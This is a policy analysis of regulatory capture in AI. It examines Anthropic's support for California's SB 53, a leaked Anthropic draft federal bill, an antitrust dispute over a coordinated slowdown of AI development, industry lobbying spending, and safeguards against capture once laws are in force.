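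AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* counted 249 cases that fit known patterns of capture in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. This shows that journalists often report industry influence. But the articles came from periods when companies were lobbying hardest, and a case of influence may not have changed any rule.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in *AI & Society*, Metcalf supports caution about safety regulation because powerful organisations could use it to enrich themselves unjustly. He describes the harms that captured safety rules could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on his argument that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions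 are a good reason to examine safety bills closely, but they do not show how often capture happens. They would also help a company that wanted weaker rules.

### A test in four questions

Someone judging a particular bill can ask these questions in order:

1. **What did the firm ask for?** Letters, proposed amendments and leaked drafts are better evidence than speeches. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public and are much less supportive in private.
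2. **What would it gain?** The estimate should include avoided costs and protection from future laws, as well as any harm to competitors.
3. **What does the text do to rivals?** This depends on who is above each threshold and what each duty costs them.
4. **Would the rule exist without the firm?** If legislators had already proposed something similar, or other groups were demanding it, the firm's support may have changed little.

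By the estimates in earlier sections, the American state transparency laws might cost B, the entrant, $230,000 a year, which is hardly enough to protect A from competition. A three-month wait for approval might cost B $45 million. The accusation that an incumbent is using regulation to keep out competitors is therefore most plausible for licensing, and a critic who suspects this should examine the incumbent's licensing proposals most closely.

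The four questions do not determine whether the rule is good. A firm may ask for a useful rule out of self-interest, or sincerely support one that would do harm, so the rule's benefits and costs to the public need a separate assessment.

### Sacks's charge and SB 53

David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture in October 2025, in response to an essay by co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of where AI was heading. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state AI bills that he said was hurting startups. The most important state bill Anthropic had supported was California's SB 53, which the governor had signed two weeks earlier.

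In its endorsement, Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and make them accountable for their commitments. It also approved of the exemptions for startups and smaller companies. In 2024, it had asked Senator Scott Wiener to soften SB 1047.

Anthropic stood to gain something. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to match those practices. But this would most affect other large developers with weaker safety practices. On the earlier estimates, the three state laws would cost B about a tenth of what they cost A, and would cost C, the small company, nothing.

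SB 53 would probably exist without Anthropic. Wiener had been working on frontier legislation since early 2024, and Anthropic endorsed this bill only days before the legislature passed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that startups are among the company's most important customers and that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. His reply is also self-interested, but the text of the law supports it, so the charge that SB 53 creates a barrier to entry fails.

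The opposite charge has somewhat more support, because CSIS found that the state bills that passed were close to existing industry practice. Industry pressure may explain this, but legislators may also have found it easier to defend duties that companies had shown they could meet.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). The 37-page draft left some penalties blank, so it was still far from finished (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

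The draft would require outside evaluators to assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. States could no longer impose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting or evaluation.

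Safety advocates objected to nearly every part of this. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or minimum standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to suspend a model would have to consider how suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model.

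The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier public statements. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changes. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law. The draft would block important parts of those laws, yet Hashim finds that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

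Avoiding duplicate state rules would save a company like A less than $690,000 a year, so protection from the government explains the draft better than compliance costs do. In June, Anthropic had taken two new models offline after a presidential order. It was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply-chain risk and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to defend itself against a capricious executive branch. A court hearing would also protect B from arbitrary decisions, so Anthropic's private interest partly coincides with a public one.

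The draft's effect on smaller developers is mixed. Its compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the one in the state laws. D, the non-profit, would count as a frontier developer for the first time, and C would become one once it doubled its training compute. This partly supports Sacks's complaint about low thresholds. However, neither developer would meet the $500 million revenue test for the draft's upper tier. The draft also has lenient audits and makes suspensions hard to impose, so these provisions do little to exclude rivals.

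Legislators did not need Anthropic to put frontier AI on their agenda. A bipartisan proposal stronger than Anthropic's, the FRONTIER Act, was already before Congress, and in September a coalition had asked senators, in a letter that ARI published, to let states go further than any federal law. Replacing the July bill with Anthropic's draft would mainly have weakened federal oversight. There is therefore better evidence here for corrosive capture than for a moat.

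So far, the leaked draft is evidence only of an attempt at capture, because no policy has changed. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and that the company promised to rewrite it. Other parts of the draft would strengthen oversight. Hashim prefers its provisions on company security to those in FRONTIER, and credits it with addressing models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

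### The antitrust dispute

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Competitors who agree to limit what they develop or sell risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Amodei wrote that it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the government mediated or at least enabled the talks. Sacks replied, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

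Both quotations appear in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson, who says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it. The column therefore states the charge but is not independent evidence for it. Its best argument is that product liability, unlike the fixed cost of an audit, grows with what a product does. The column adds that Amodei's essay did not mention liability.

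A more direct reason for the companies to want such an agreement is that it could save them a great deal of money. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing. If an agreement let it spend 10% less without falling behind its main rivals, it would save about $1 billion a quarter. No compliance rule discussed so far would be worth nearly as much to the company.

The effect on entrants depends on who has to slow down, as it does with the limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act draft. Bolt (2026), in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, objects that the slowdown is meant for everyone, which would help the companies already in front. He is right about the version of the plan that slows everyone.

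Amodei, as quoted in the column, asks for less than a general exemption from antitrust law. A narrow exemption could cover agreements about safety tests, security and the conditions for pausing, but not about prices, customers or ordinary release dates. Officials could attend the meetings and publish a record, new entrants could have the right to join, and the exemption could expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. Congress could also avoid the antitrust problem by setting a limit itself, since companies don't need an agreement with one another to obey a law.

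### Who pays to oppose regulation

Several large AI companies have spent money opposing strict AI rules, which suggests that such rules don't reliably protect them. The largest campaign is Leading the Future, a political committee that supports and opposes candidates according to their views on AI. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges.

| Funder or group | Sum | Position | Stated reason |
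|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $100 million pledged at launch | One federal standard in place of differing state laws | State laws would slow innovation and help China |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A main backer of Leading the Future | Regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development | Heavy rules hurt startups |
| Meta | About $65 million for state election campaigns; $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 | Fewer state restrictions on AI | State rules could stifle innovation |
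| OpenAI | $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 and preferred federal rules | State rules could slow progress and drive engineers away |
| Anthropic | $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards | Supports transparency laws and testing | Powerful models need public oversight |

The federal lobbying figures cover every subject on which the companies lobbied, so the sums are not directly comparable. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is also a main backer of Leading the Future, but as an individual. OpenAI's own position has changed since 2024, as its request to strengthen SB 53 shows. Trade associations also spend heavily. Wei and colleagues mention a $25 million campaign by one association to advertise beneficial uses of AI.

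Existing frontier laws cost too little to explain this spending. Meta's $65 million would cover A's estimated cost of complying with the three state laws for about 30 years. The opponents may expect much stricter laws, such as ones that impose liability or require approval, or they may be more worried about state rules on chatbots and children. They may also believe the reasons they give. The low cost of compliance also weakens the entry-barrier charge, because it would make little sense to spend $20 million to impose such a small cost on a company like B.

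Critics of regulation have interests as well. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Meta wants to release models with few restrictions. For this reason, Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere. But if the critics' arguments can be sound despite their interests, so can Anthropic's.

Economists use the term "Bootleggers and Baptists" for an alliance between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it brings them customers. An article from the R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory helps explain how a rule can attract enough support to pass, but judging the rule still requires working out whether the Baptists are right.

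### Capture after a law passes

Companies get another chance to shape a law when officials begin to apply it. By then, the statute can provide a clearer measure of the public interest. Writing for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using what the legislature enacted as that measure, so that capture means moving policy away from the statute and towards what the industry wants. This test can't be applied to a bill, but it lets outsiders compare a regulator's decisions with the statute.

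Regulators' dependence on company expertise is the hardest problem to avoid, because developers know much more about their models than anyone else does. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. Regulators can also come to see the industry's assumptions as common sense, even if no one tries to mislead them. Governments can reduce this dependence by paying enough to hire their own specialists, giving them direct access to models, and funding outside researchers who do not need money or computing power from AI companies.

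Standards bodies favour whoever can afford to send people to their meetings. Large firms could use these bodies to write expensive tests that only they can run, or easy tests that every model passes. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately delaying work on AI standards, which would help anyone who wanted to avoid control. Governments could pay for small developers and independent researchers to take part, publish each company's proposals, and let the regulator write the standard itself if the standards body misses a deadline.

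Staff movement between government and industry, often called the *revolving door*, gives companies contacts and inside knowledge. Cédric O, a former French minister responsible for digital policy, became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Neither case proves that a rule changed as a result. The experts disagreed about how serious the problem was in early 2024, but some expected it to grow once governments had rules to enforce.

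A long ban on moving between government and industry would leave regulators short of people who understand frontier models. A better rule might let former officials work for a developer but bar them from lobbying their old agency for a year or two. Officials who came from a developer could stay out of decisions about it for a similar period. Ethics offices would need staff who understand the industry well enough to recognise a conflict of interest.

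Outside auditors need similar rules. Sacks argued in September that METR, the testing organisation that Amodei wanted to place inside AI companies, was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A regulator could require every auditor to disclose its funders and its employees' previous jobs, and could refuse an assignment if the ties were too close.

Disclosing meetings between officials and companies costs little, though one of the experts expected it to help only slightly. Publishing the reasons for regulatory decisions would probably help more. If New York's regulator had to explain publicly why it accepted each developer's safety framework, outsiders could check whether it was holding A to the level of detail the law requires. They could also check whether B, once large enough to need a framework, had to meet a stricter standard than A.
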